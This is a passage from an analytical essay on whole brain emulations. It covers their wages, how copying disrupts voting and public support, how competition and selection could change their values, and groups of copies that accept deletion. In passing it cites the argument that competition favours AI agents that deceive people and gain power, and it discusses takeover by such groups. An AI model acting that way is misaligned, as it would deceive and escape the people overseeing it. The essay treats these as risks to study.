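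If an AI system could do the same work as an emulation for $1,000 a year, wages in the example would fall past $10,000 to $1,000, and an emulation's pay would cover a tenth of its costs. Epoch AI makes this argument about humans, and puts the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. It argues that comparative advantage, which people often raise in reply, guarantees humans some kind of job, in the work where they are least inferior, but not one that pays for their food. Nor would it guarantee an emulation a job that pays for its electricity.

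The first emulations would cost far more than $10,000 a year. An emulation that needed 20,000 processors, each renting for $1 an hour, would cost about $175 million a year to run. That cost would have to fall by a factor of more than 10,000 before the example applied, and AI would also be getting cheaper during that time.

Some jobs might remain even after transformative AI. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* predicts that humans will keep an advantage over AI in certain jobs, though AI would change those jobs a great deal too. Emulations could do some of this work if customers and the law treated them as human. A court might insist on a human judge, or a family might want advice from an emulation of someone they had trusted for years. Companies might hire emulations to oversee AI systems, since a faithful emulation would start with human values. They might also want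 emulations as test subjects, to learn how people would react to a drug or an advertisement. An AI would be a poor substitute in these tests, but emulations used as test subjects would be among those most in need of protection.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income. He put the chance that it would prove a useful guide at 80%, up from at least 5% in the book. The 80% now looks much too high, but he is right that emulations would still compete with one another in a small market. If the law reserved a million jobs for human minds at $100,000 each, anyone could still start more copies of the best candidates, and pay would fall just as it does in the example. The exception would be work for which customers wanted one particular person, because that person's lineage could keep the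 price up by making few copies.

Wage rules would therefore matter mainly in jobs that AI could not take. Elsewhere, a minimum wage would protect nobody, because employers would not hire emulations, and a tax on each emulation would fall on minds with no earnings. Emulations with enough savings could live on them, as Hanson expects humans to do. The others would need public support or help from relatives.

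## Votes and public support when citizens can be copied

Emulations that can't earn a living will depend on public support, and in a democracy voters decide how generous that support is. Copying causes trouble for both voting and public support, because each new copy adds a voter and a claimant. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". They think a universal basic income would also soon require limits on reproduction.

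The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in *robot rights rule* (2015), asked which right to take from a sentient machine that can reproduce, "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate". In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), he asked whether an AI that made ten million copies of itself every second should get a vote for each copy. Choosing between copying and voting is more painful with emulations, because many of them will remember voting as humans.

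### The price of an election

Suppose a party loses an election by 4.9 million votes to 5.1 million. If it had started 200,001 copies of one loyal supporter and they had all voted, it would have won by one vote. At $10,000 a year each, running the copies for one day costs about $5.5 million, or $27 a vote. The party wouldn't have to persuade them, because a few hours earlier they were all the same supporter. If voting takes an hour, the party can run them in 24 one-hour shifts, which reduces the cost to about $230,000.

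Rules that protect emulations would raise this price. If the party had to deposit a month's running costs and a $2,500 storage fund for each copy, it would need about $670 million. A rich backer might still pay that to control a government, and the other side could respond by copying its own supporters. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

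Designers of online voting already worry about "Sybil attacks", in which one person registers many fake identities. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) sets the goal of admitting only real, natural persons, with one vote each. That could exclude every emulation, depending on how the law defines a natural person. But the party's 200,001 voters are real people, not fake identities, and if they keep running they will have to live under the government they elect.

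The same paper requires that voters be able to express their true intent without coercion, which almost all electronic voting fails to ensure. Emulations would find it especially hard to vote in secret, because a host could watch an emulation fill in its ballot, or run a trial copy the day before to see how it would vote.

### Dividing a fixed fund

Suppose a government has $100 billion a year for a basic income and pays ten million people $10,000 each. If copying doubles the population every month, there will be 10.24 billion claimants after ten months, and each will get $9.77. A human would starve on that, but an emulation could survive by running at about a thousandth of human speed. Paying people according to how much they benefit would be no better for humans because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the money might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

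A real fund would probably grow, because copies work and pay taxes. Hanson thinks an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, and a fund that doubled every month could keep paying each claimant $10,000. But in the earlier wage example, output grows only with the square root of the number of workers. A fund that kept pace with output would be 32 times as large after ten months and would pay each claimant about $312.

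Giving each lineage a single stipend would protect the fund, but a hundred copies can't live on a hundredth of a stipend each. This problem came up in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of democracy among emulations that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute started on the forum LessWrong. One commenter asked what would stop somebody who was content with the minimum from making copies until the government went broke. The commenter added that if illegal copies had no right to support, the result would be slavery.

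As with storage, it seems better to collect the money before a copy exists. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. For an emulation that costs $10,000 a year to run, a bond that covered the cost forever would have to be $500,000 if savings earned 2% above inflation. Hardly anyone on a subsistence wage could raise that much. A smaller bond could cover storage and a few years of running, with public support for copies that later couldn't support themselves. The government would still need some limit on copying, because a recession could put millions of copies out of work at once.

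### Sharing a vote within a lineage

A voting rule for copies should cope with two different cases. In one, a party starts its copies the night before the vote. In the other, Ada and her copy Bea shared their first forty years, have lived apart for the fifty since, and now disagree about politics.

| Rule | Copies made the night before | Ada and Bea after fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per lineage | add no votes | one vote between them |
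| Vote divided at copying | add no votes | half a vote each |
| Votes weighted by speed | count in full | a full vote each, at human speed |
| Waiting period | can't vote yet | a full vote each |
| Separate chambers | could take over the emulations' chamber | a full vote each, in different chambers |
| Limits on copying | illegal above the limit | a full vote each |

The simplest proposal is "one upload, one vote", which counts the biological people whose brains were scanned. If a person died during scanning, their emulation would inherit their vote. If the original is still alive, or the emulation has copies, they would all share one vote. Nobody could gain votes by copying, so humans would have less to fear from giving emulations political rights.

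The lineage then has to decide how to use its vote. If the majority decides, Cleo could disagree with Ada and Bea for centuries and never affect an election. Hanson suggested in 1994 that large families of copies would find obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures. That is plausible for recent copies but less so for copies who have diverged.

Alternatively, each copy could cast a fraction of a vote. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed dividing a person's voting power whenever they make a copy. The total would stay the same, and the political balance would shift only when somebody changed their mind. Shulman and Bostrom also mention that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates.

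A citizen's vote could be split each time someone is copied, or shared equally across the whole lineage. Suppose Ada makes Bea, and Bea later makes Cleo. If each maker splits her own vote with her copy, Ada keeps half and the other two have a quarter each. With equal shares, all three have a third, so Ada loses a sixth of a vote because of Bea's decision. Splitting at each copying seems fairer, but it leaves copies that a thief starts from a stolen scan with no vote, since nobody agreed to share one with them.

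Both versions defeat the party completely, but they are unfair to Bea. If Ada had given birth to twins fifty years ago, each twin would have a full vote by now. The unfairness could become much greater if most emulations were copied from a few people, and Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive lineages. If 100 million emulations came from 1,000 people, they would share 1,000 votes, against ten million for the humans in the example, and would have almost no say over the laws on hosting, deletion and pay.

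### Speed and waiting

In Hanson's summary of *The Age of Em*, one vote per emulation "works badly". Weighting votes by speed seems feasible but requires intrusive monitoring. Under speed weighting, an emulation running at ten times human speed would have ten votes. It would also experience a four-year term as forty years, as a commenter in *Ideas wanted* noted. Since running costs are roughly proportional to speed, a party could not get extra votes by spreading its hardware over many slow copies.

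But the party could still run 200,001 copies at human speed on polling day and win for $5.5 million. Weighting votes by average speed since the last election would be safer. With elections every four years, 200,001 extra votes would then cost $8 billion, though officials would have to know how fast every emulation had run over the whole four years.

Another commenter objected that rich people could buy speed and therefore votes. The reply was that they probably have cheaper ways to buy influence. Perhaps, but most democracies ban buying votes, and this rule would make it legal. It would also leave emulations that had retired to slow speeds with almost no vote, even though Hanson thinks their survival will depend on the society around them staying stable. A retiree at a thousandth of human speed would have a thousandth of a vote, and could lose everything in a war that faster emulations voted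 for.

A **waiting period** would let copies diverge before they could vote. Parents may teach their children their own politics, but the children must wait 18 years to vote. For emulations, the law would have to count both calendar time and subjective time. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live 18 subjective years in less than a week, while a paused emulation would not change in 18 calendar years.

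Several people in the discussion doubted that waiting for copies to diverge would be enough. Someone could design copies to stay alike, and competition might favour them. A test of how much a copy had changed would be easy to cheat. If the government specified how copies must differ so that they would vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

If a party's copies earn enough to cover their running costs, it can also start 200,001 of them and collect their votes 18 years later at almost no expense. One commenter compared copying to an ethnic group outbreeding its neighbours, but a thousand times faster, and said that people already kill each other over such population shifts.

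### Separate chambers and limits on copying

Biological and emulated citizens could each elect a chamber, with new laws needing the approval of both. Copies made the night before an election could not outvote humans, but they could take over the emulations' chamber, which would still need a rule about copies. The arrangement would also frustrate fast emulations, since a week's recess in the human chamber would feel like 19 years to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

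A more serious objection is that separate chambers would divide politics mainly between humans and emulations. Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves the seats in its upper house for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against a Roma citizen and a Jewish citizen who could not stand for election. Hanson argued in 1994 that the best way to keep the peace with emulations is to integrate them as fully as possible. Segregated groups have often rebelled, but short people don't rise up against tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. A human veto over a few matters, such as taking away humans' existing pensions and property, would give humans some protection and cause less deadlock than separate chambers would.

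*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers another way to protect an outnumbered humanity, by creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold human rights. Shulman and Bostrom defend this partly by arguing that anyone who builds a new mind has to give it some motives, and there may be no obvious default. An emulation does start with a default, the original's values, so this argument doesn't justify editing those values.

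If the law **limits copying** instead, for example with permits, every lawful copy can have a full vote. Critics in *Ideas wanted* expected that either unlicensed copies without votes would become a huge majority, or the government would brutally repress an illegal underworld because it had to grant full rights to every copy it found. Somebody suggested deterring illegal copying by transferring the maker's property and rights to the copy. This might frighten a human, but an emulation may have no reason to care which of its successors ends up with the property, and a hundred illegal copies would each get only a hundredth of it.

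The most promising arrangement is probably a mixture in which the law limits how many copies anyone may start, lets each new copy share its maker's vote at first, and gives it a full vote after 18 years. The party would gain no votes by making copies the night before the election, and Bea would have had a full vote for decades. The limit would have to apply to each lineage. If the government instead sold permits to the highest bidder, a rich party could buy them and wait for its copies to get full votes.

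### Whether unequal votes create a lower caste

Bradley and Saad count disenfranchisement among the wrongs that OpenMind does to Emma. She has to obey laws she has no say in, although her mind is much like an adult human's. The company doesn't even let her form political opinions, in case her views annoy its customers. Bradley and Saad argue that rational agents with her capacities have a significant interest in helping to shape the rules they live under. Copies with only a fraction of a vote have the same complaint. Voters with full votes could cut the copies' public support or weaken the laws that protect them, and even a large number of copies might lack the political power to stop this.

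Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. Very different minds may call for different treatment, but Shulman and Bostrom say this excuse does not apply to whole brain emulations, which are very similar to human minds.

Bostrom and Shulman make an exception for illegally mass-produced copies, whose political power could be limited. Such limits would reduce both the incentive to make these copies and the damage they could do, and need not lower their moral status. Democracies already deny the vote to children and most foreign residents without denying that their lives matter.

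This answer is convincing for copies made the night before an election, but less so as the copies get older, because they did nothing wrong. In *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that disadvantaged children born outside marriage, reasoning that penalising the child is an unjust and ineffectual way to deter the parents. Withholding votes from copies would be a far more effective deterrent, since the party makes them only for their votes. But it would still be hard on the copies, and a lifelong restriction on people who might never die would make them a caste. The restriction should therefore end after a fixed period, and any copies they later make should not inherit it.

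The exception for illegal copies also doesn't justify giving Bea half a vote forever, since she was created lawfully. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans who could duplicate themselves. Many would probably agree to share a vote with a new duplicate for 18 years, but few would agree to share it for life.

The party's 200,001 copies can't wait 18 years for public support, because they need electricity from their first hour, whether or not they can vote. The party should pay for the electricity.

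## How competition among emulations could change their values

An 18-year wait for the vote gives copies time to become different from their maker, perhaps in ways the maker dislikes. Experience changes everyone, and a host may edit its emulations. Values can also shift across a population without anybody changing their mind, through what biologists call selection, if emulations with some values leave more copies than others. Suppose half of all emulated accountants love accountancy and the other half would rather be gardening. If clients pay for more copies of those who love accountancy, the would-be gardeners will become rare in the profession, even though nobody set out to remove them.

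### Why emulations would evolve quickly

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, they must pass their differences on, and some must leave more descendants than others because of those differences.

Selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, and emulations would meet these conditions better than humans do. Hosts could scan people of every temperament and then edit the emulations. A copy starts with everything in its maker's mind, including recent opinions, whereas a child gets half of each parent's genes and often doesn't follow their advice. If Hanson is right that the 1,000 most productive lineages would earn most wages, some emulations would also be copied far more than others.

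Cheap hardware would not prevent selection among emulations. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that selection doesn't require a struggle over resources. It happens even when every lineage is growing exponentially, as long as some grow faster than others.

The traits that spread depend on who decides what to copy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will produce AI agents that deceive people and gain power, because selfish variants usually have an advantage. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted in a reader's comment on Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), is less worried. Dogs evolve too, but most are meek and friendly because breeders control which ones reproduce. Boudry thinks AI is still domesticated in this sense, since people decide which systems to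 develop and release.

A host that controls copying could, like a dog breeder, select for the extreme compliance that Bostrom and Shulman feared. If emulations control their own copying, Hendrycks's argument applies instead, and those most eager to copy themselves will become common.

### The Price equation

The theorist George Price published a general equation for this kind of change in the early 1970s. For one generation, meaning one round of copying, it can take this form:

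change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

- z is how much of the trait an emulation has.
- w is the number of emulations in the next generation that descend from it, including itself if it keeps running.
- W is the average of w across the population.
- Δz is the average trait of its descendants minus its own.
- E means the average over all emulations in the present generation.
- Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is negative if emulations with more of the trait tend to leave fewer copies.

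The first term of the Price equation is selection, and the second is change in transmission, which covers every way descendants end up different from the emulations they came from, such as through edits, training and experience. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the equation applies to learning and culture as well as genes.

Suppose the trait is leisure, and z is the percentage of waking time that an emulation keeps for itself. Half the population has z = 20 and leaves one descendant each, and the other half has z = 10 and leaves an average of 1.1 each. Mean leisure is 15%, W is 1.05, and the average of w × z is 15.5. The covariance is 15.5 − 1.05 × 15 = −0.25, and dividing by W shows that selection lowers mean leisure by 0.24 percentage points. Suppose also that the training given to each new generation cuts everyone's leisure by one point.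 Then Δz is −1 for every emulation, so the second term is −1. Mean leisure falls to about 13.8%. Training accounts for four-fifths of the fall, so a government that tracked only which emulations left the most descendants would miss most of the change.

Critics have compared the equation to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know. The equation follows from definitions, so predicting whether an emulation that takes leisure will be copied less requires separate evidence about how emulations work. But the equation identifies everything that a law against unwanted change could act on.

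### From one in a thousand to half

Suppose one lineage makes up a thousandth of all emulations, and its members leave 1% more copies per generation than everyone else. If z is 1 for members and 0 for others, mean z is the lineage's share of the population. Members' copies are always members, so Δz is zero and only selection can change that share.

The lineage starts with one member for every 999 others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The lineage makes up half the population when 1.01ᵗ = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.01, or about 694 generations.

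| Lineage's share | Generations | If each takes a day | If each takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 232 | 8 months | 5,800 years |
| 50% | 694 | 1.9 years | 17,350 years |
| 99% | 1,156 | 3.2 years | 28,900 years |

Hardly anyone would notice the lineage for the first eight months, but within another two and a half years it would make up almost the entire population. The others need not die out, since their numbers could keep growing in a growing economy even as their share shrank.

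The comparison with humans assumes that shorter generations don't reduce the lineage's advantage per generation. If the lineage instead gains 1% a year, however often its members copy themselves, it needs 694 years to reach half. But employers who chose each morning which saved states to run might give the best workers an advantage much larger than 1%. At 10% a day, the lineage would reach half in less than eleven weeks.

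### What might disappear

Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition could remove most of what people value while leaving a busy, technically advanced economy. In one, uploads gradually hand over their mental work to specialised modules that they can buy or share, such as one for arithmetic and another for negotiation. The most efficient bundle of modules need not resemble a human mind or be conscious. Eventually, the modules could do all the work without anyone being conscious.

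In Bostrom's second scenario, workers remain conscious but have no fun. Humour, games, art, friendship and idle conversation disappear because they take time away from work, leaving only repetitive tasks that improve some measure of output in the eighth decimal place. Bostrom considers the reply that people evolved to play and make art partly because doing so well advertises a good brain. But an employer who could test an emulation directly would not need it to advertise.

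The second scenario could happen sooner, because there are already many workaholics to scan and nobody would have to redesign a brain to create a population of them. Removing the need for play altogether, or removing consciousness, would require changing how a brain works. An unedited emulation that never relaxed would presumably work less well. If Ned Block is right that programs can't be conscious, emulations would not be conscious in the first place.

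In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the adoption of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nobody could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole. Assadi thinks competition between digital minds might produce more joy in work, or more fear of doing it badly. Either could raise output, so we can know that hard workers will multiply without knowing whether they will be happy.

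People today can keep many uncompetitive habits because they are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes so fast that the most competitive customs rarely have time to become dominant before conditions change again. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Emulations on a subsistence wage would have no such surplus, and with one-day generations a custom could become dominant within a few years. The habits people keep today may therefore not show that competition is weaker than Bostrom feared.

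### Edits that rivals can't refuse

Shulman adds that competition could force emulations to accept edits they consider dangerous, such as one that might raise productivity but carries some risk of insanity or changed values. If a small gain in output lets a lineage expand enormously, and a lineage that falls behind can't pay for hardware, a cautious lineage can't wait for better tests without risking its survival.

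Suppose emulations earn wages equal to their running cost of $10,000, and each new edit raises output by 5% but has a 1% chance of changing an emulation's values. Once rivals can do 5% more work for the same money, an unedited worker can charge only about $9,520 and can't cover its running cost. Accepting the edit looks sensible, since the emulation has a 99% chance of keeping its values and would otherwise have to pause or end. After 69 such edits, the lineages that accepted them all are 29 times as productive as at the start, and half of them no longer have their original values.

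Some people who worry about AI have described a faster version, in which uploads run evolutionary algorithms on themselves: they make many random variants of their own minds, test them, keep the best and repeat. Uploads could become more intelligent this way without understanding how their brains work. Most random changes to a brain do damage, so each round would create many broken minds. The process would also spread any value that happened to go with high test scores and reduce any that went with low ones, even if the experimenters hadn't thought about it, so z in the equation can be a trait that nobody is testing for.

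The people who started such a programme would probably be unusual to begin with. The first volunteers for scanning may have a high tolerance for risk. Those who then experiment on themselves will be people who are not horrified by creating broken copies. Both tendencies make cautious people less likely to be in charge. However, enthusiasts for uploading are often also worried about AI safety, which makes caution more likely.

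By the same argument, the result would probably fall somewhere between a very good future and extinction, because uploads begin with human values and may lose only some of them. There is also a slightly higher risk of something worse than extinction, since human brains already have a capacity for malice. It may help if the experimenters leave long gaps between rounds, giving the improved minds time to work out how to protect their values, or if they stop early and use the minds' extra intelligence for safer research. But if anyone could run the algorithm, the least patient group would get furthest, which is a reason for heavy regulation or a monopoly on the technology.

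### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) considered an extreme case of selection when he asked how alien colonists would behave after spreading from star to star for a very long time. He assumed that colonists differ in their values, that each colony acts independently, and that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so whoever reaches a star first gets it.

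A colony grows for a while and then launches ships, many of which fail on the way. If it has resources R to spend on ships, each ship costs C, and it must launch A ships for one to survive, then it founds G = R/(C × A) new colonies. If G is 2, the colony could have launched fewer ships earlier and still replaced itself. Colonists who did so would get ahead, and after many generations only their descendants would be at the frontier. This continues until G falls to 1. At that point, a colony that can build a thousand ships sends them on a journey so fast or so long that 999 are lost.

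In Hanson's account of space colonization, colonists put everything they can into speed, and those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Shulman applies this to emulations and considers the outcome especially tragic because the same resources could have supported a vast number of good lives.

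The model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Hanson says it largely leaves out property rights and other coordination between colonies, as well as slower waves of settlers with different preferences. In a later essay, he wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008).

It also matters why the colonists are hurrying. If they value speed for its own sake, they will never stop. But Assadi describes groups that compete hard for a time and turn to what they care about once they are safe from rivals. A lineage of emulations could do the same on Earth by working without a break until it was rich and then turning to something it valued more, such as gardening. The lineage would have to earn more than subsistence and avoid coming to love the work for its own sake. Defence would also have to be easier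 than attack, so that the lineage could keep its wealth after it stopped competing.

### Remedies suggested by the equation

A government could slow these changes by reducing the variation between emulations, making copying more equal, stopping descendants from changing, or allowing fewer generations a year. The table applies one measure of each kind to the leisure example, treating the two halves of the population as two lineages. Changes are in percentage points of leisure per generation.

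| Measure | From selection | In transmission |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.24 | −1 |
| Edit licences that halve the gap between the two types | −0.06 | −1 |
| Equal copying quotas for each lineage | 0 | −1 |
| Restarts from saved states | −0.24 | 0 |
| Generations 30 times as long | −0.24, but 30 times less often | −1, but 30 times less often |

Licensing edits to emulations works better than one might expect, because selection on a trait depends on how much the trait varies. Price showed that the covariance between a trait, z, and the number of copies made, w, equals the variance of z multiplied by the slope of the best straight line relating w to z. If licensing halves the gap between two types and the slope stays the same, both the variance and the effect of selection fall to a quarter. But licences do nothing about differences that nobody engineered. An employer who copied one unusually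 compliant person a million times would change the workforce just as much without editing anyone. Licensing officials would also have to recognise edits that alter values, which sellers would describe as aids to concentration.

Equal quotas remove selection between lineages, however much they differ, because every lineage leaves the same number of copies. Selection within each lineage can continue. Gardner shows that total selection is the sum of selection between groups and the average selection within them. If Ada's lineage had a thousand places and gave them all to descendants of one member, Cleo, then Cleo's values would spread without breaking the quota. Someone could also recruit thousands of like-minded people to be scanned, and each would get a new quota.

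Letting lineages trade their quotas would undo most of the quotas' benefit. In the earlier wage example, an ordinary emulation can pay $10,000 for a permit, while one that produces 5% more can pay $11,000. The more productive emulation would outbid the others until its lineage held most of the permits. Quotas should therefore not be tradable between lineages, even though some permits will then go to less productive workers.

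**Restarts** undo any change in an emulation's values since its state was saved. They would not have delayed the lineage in the first example, since its members never changed. Restarts also erase useful skills learned since the save, so an employer that wants up-to-date workers has to save a new state after each round of training, and that state will include any change in values. An emulation restarted every morning from a well-rested state might never need a day off, which would speed up the loss of leisure. Because a restart also deletes the current version of the emulation, restarts suit mainly emulations that accept deletion willingly, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms would.

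Quotas and restarts work better together. If every lineage has the same quota and fills it from one saved state, there is no selection between lineages and no variation within them. But the emulations would lose what they had learned each time they were restarted.

Slower generations would give people more time to notice changes in emulations' values. With one generation a month, the lineage that leaves 1% more copies would need 58 years to reach half the population. But values would still change in the same direction, and emulations that run for longer between copyings would have more time to change through experience. A country that stayed at one generation a day would also get 30 rounds of improvement for every one in a country that slowed to one a month.

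In his essay, Bostrom favoured changing which traits lead to more copies, which alters the slope in Price's formula. James Hughes's proposal for compulsory leisure would do this, because being willing to work through the evening would no longer bring extra copies. This seems better than trying to keep everyone alike, because it leaves people free to differ and lowers the reward only for traits that cause trouble. Officials would still have to decide in advance which traits cause trouble.

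All these measures fail if rivals elsewhere can ignore them, which is why Bostrom thought a singleton might be necessary. Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. Leaving aside extinction or a takeover by AI, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are missing. To estimate that, we multiply the chances that each is missing, given that the earlier ones are missing too. If each chance is 50%, the minimum is 12.5%. The numbers are guesses, but anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident that at least one of the three will be present.

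### Must descendants share our values?

Hanson accepts that competition would change values and questions whether that would be so bad. *On Disowning Descendants* notes that foragers often despised the ways of neighbouring farmers, and that farmers often despised those of industrial society. Hanson compares people who reject their likely descendants to parents about to disown a child for refusing to fight in a war. He thinks the parents should first ask whether patriotism is really one of their core values or an opinion they picked up somewhere. He wants people to look at a future era as its typical residents would, including what those residents enjoy and take pride in. To those who still object after that, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

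The worry is also very old. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) wrote that it matters little whether our descendants are machines or flesh. He thought people were troubled that descendants could be more capable and have different values, and noted that parents have always tried to pass on their own values, "with modest success". In 2025 Hanson argued that a popular case against building superhuman AI is too broad. If training or selection makes a mind's later wants unpredictable, and joy is rare among possible minds, then any descendants who change will be joyless and dangerous, including biological ones. Hanson himself thinks joy is probably common among possible minds.

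This argument is more persuasive for emulations than for AI, because emulations start with human capacities for joy. But one reply is that good things have lasted partly because people who valued them deliberately made more of them. Engineers can alter an engine many times without ruining it, whereas random changes to its blueprint soon would. The values of past societies did often change through war and accident, but human brains limited how strange the results could be, and edited emulations would not have that limit.

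Hanson has also appealed to evolution. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that people should free their artificial descendants to choose what they become. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and criticises a passage in which he calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight one's descendants for being strange, since natural selection favours instincts to help them. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle what people should want, because natural selection also favours instincts that most people are glad to restrain.

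A better argument is that preventing change is also dangerous. In The Trajectory's interview *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order. A population of emulations kept from changing by quotas and restarts would be at particular risk, because it could not respond to anything its founders had not foreseen.

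Part of the disagreement is about which values matter. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports an exchange in which someone called Katja is happy for her tastes in food to change, but wants to keep having food she likes. When asked what change would worry her, she suggests AIs that only want to make a profit. Hanson replies that people already want to make a profit, but this overlooks the word "only". Unlike someone who gives up gardening for chess, an accountant who can no longer enjoy anything except accountancy has lost something that most people would consider basic.

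Evidence could settle some of the dispute. If play, friendship and rest make emulations more productive, competition will preserve them, and much of Bostrom's second scenario will not happen. Researchers could test this with small groups of emulations, provided they agreed to take part. It would also help to know how much of the variation in values survives copying and training, and how much that variation affects the number of copies an emulation leaves.

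Emulation would also let people follow Hanson's advice literally. A host could run a copy of an emulation saved before decades of competition and let that earlier person spend a month with her descendants. If most visitors envied their descendants, the critics' case would be weaker, and if most were appalled, Hanson would have to explain why their judgement should not count. The visitors' reactions might only reflect old-fashioned values, but they would know far more about those lives than anyone can today.

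Neither the visitors nor Hanson's method of looking at the future through its residents' eyes would detect a loss of consciousness. An emulation that felt nothing could still describe its pride in its work, and would probably do so convincingly if customers liked to hear it. The strictest licensing should therefore apply to edits of the brain systems that the leading theories connect with consciousness, even if the edited emulations say they are happier than before.

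## Groups of copies that act as one

By the end of her first week, Cleo had robbed an insurer and left Ada and Bea to face the consequences. Copies who treat each other like that gain very little from a shared past. In the 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman considered copies who would behave differently. Shulman defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations who will each accept deletion if it serves the group's shared aims. Members have separate minds and needn't be able to read each other's thoughts. They may still argue, tell jokes and dislike their jobs.

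### What a group gains if nobody minds deletion

The simplest gain comes from using only rested workers. A host saves a worker's state regularly and picks out the saved state from when she was working best. When a short job comes in, the host starts a copy from that state, lets it finish the job, deletes it and gives the hardware to the next copy. If the job needs background reading, one copy does the reading, and the host saves its state and starts copies from there for the rest of the work.

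Shulman thinks replacing workers with fresh copies could multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than an hour. This is plausible. Someone who works 8 hours in 24 and averages 60% of her best produces a fifth of what a permanently fresh worker would. A workaholic who manages 12 hours at 80% produces two-fifths, so replacing her with fresh copies would raise output 2.5 times. Hanson's estimate for spurs is similar, a factor of two or three. But an office with 1,000 desks and one-hour jobs would delete 24,000 copies a day.

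Fresh workers raise output only once. Shulman expects more from experiments in training, because their gains accumulate. A group could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. If the methods' effects on output follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 1,000 copies should beat the average by about 3.2%, and output would double after 22 rounds. A million copies would raise the gain per round to only about 4.9%.

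The group could run similar trials on edits to the emulation software, and delete the many copies that the edits damaged. This resembles what OpenMind did to Emma, except that the subjects volunteer. However, a copy that has gone mad can't confirm that it still consents. Some successful methods would work only on the brain they were developed for. Rivals could not use those, so the lineage's lead would grow.

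Experiments can produce trustworthy workers as well as skilled ones. Copies from one saved state start with the same motives, so testers can put some of them through staged temptations, inspect their software, and use fresh copies for the real work. The working copies agree to be deleted before experience can change them. The group then has any number of workers whose loyalties it knows and who will cooperate even where no law requires it. Being identical also makes the copies easier to attack. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it until they found a psychological weakness, then exploit that weakness in every other copy.

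Shared aims would also let a group keep its prices up without patents. A superorganism that supplied all the workers in the earlier wage example would stop copying at 25 million, when each earned $20,000, because that would maximize its profit, at $250 billion a year. Self-interested copies could not keep to this limit, because anyone who started one more copy would gain nearly $10,000 a year and leave the others to bear most of the fall in pay. Shulman presents such restraint as a way to fund further research, but it is also a cartel. It would cost the owners of capital as much as the $20,000 minimum wage would, and it works only while no other lineage can do the job.

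### How such groups could start

Shulman's definition does not specify why the members accept deletion. Some might accept it because of their views on identity. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. But as Shulman admits, the question was about a person's successor, not about another copy made from the same source. When a host deletes a copy after an hour's work, nobody remembers the hour, so someone willing to use the machine could still refuse to be that copy.

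Devotion to a cause would make even people who think deletion is death willing to be deleted. Shulman suggests that a soldier prepared to die once for her country might be prepared to do it a hundred million times if other copies took over her commitments.

Training could then strengthen whatever willingness people start with. Suppose Ada cares equally about her successors Bea and Cleo, but Bea and Cleo each care only about themselves. They will waste effort fighting over things that Ada would be happy for either to have. So even if Ada cares about nobody except her successors, she has a reason to make them care about each other.

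### Why Shulman expects them to take over

When emulations earn only enough to survive, a superorganism would push its rivals' pay below that level, as a productive edit does, but on a larger scale. If it got 2.5 times as much work from the same hardware, work that used to earn $10,000 would eventually earn $4,000, and an emulation that wanted to go on living couldn't pay for its computer.

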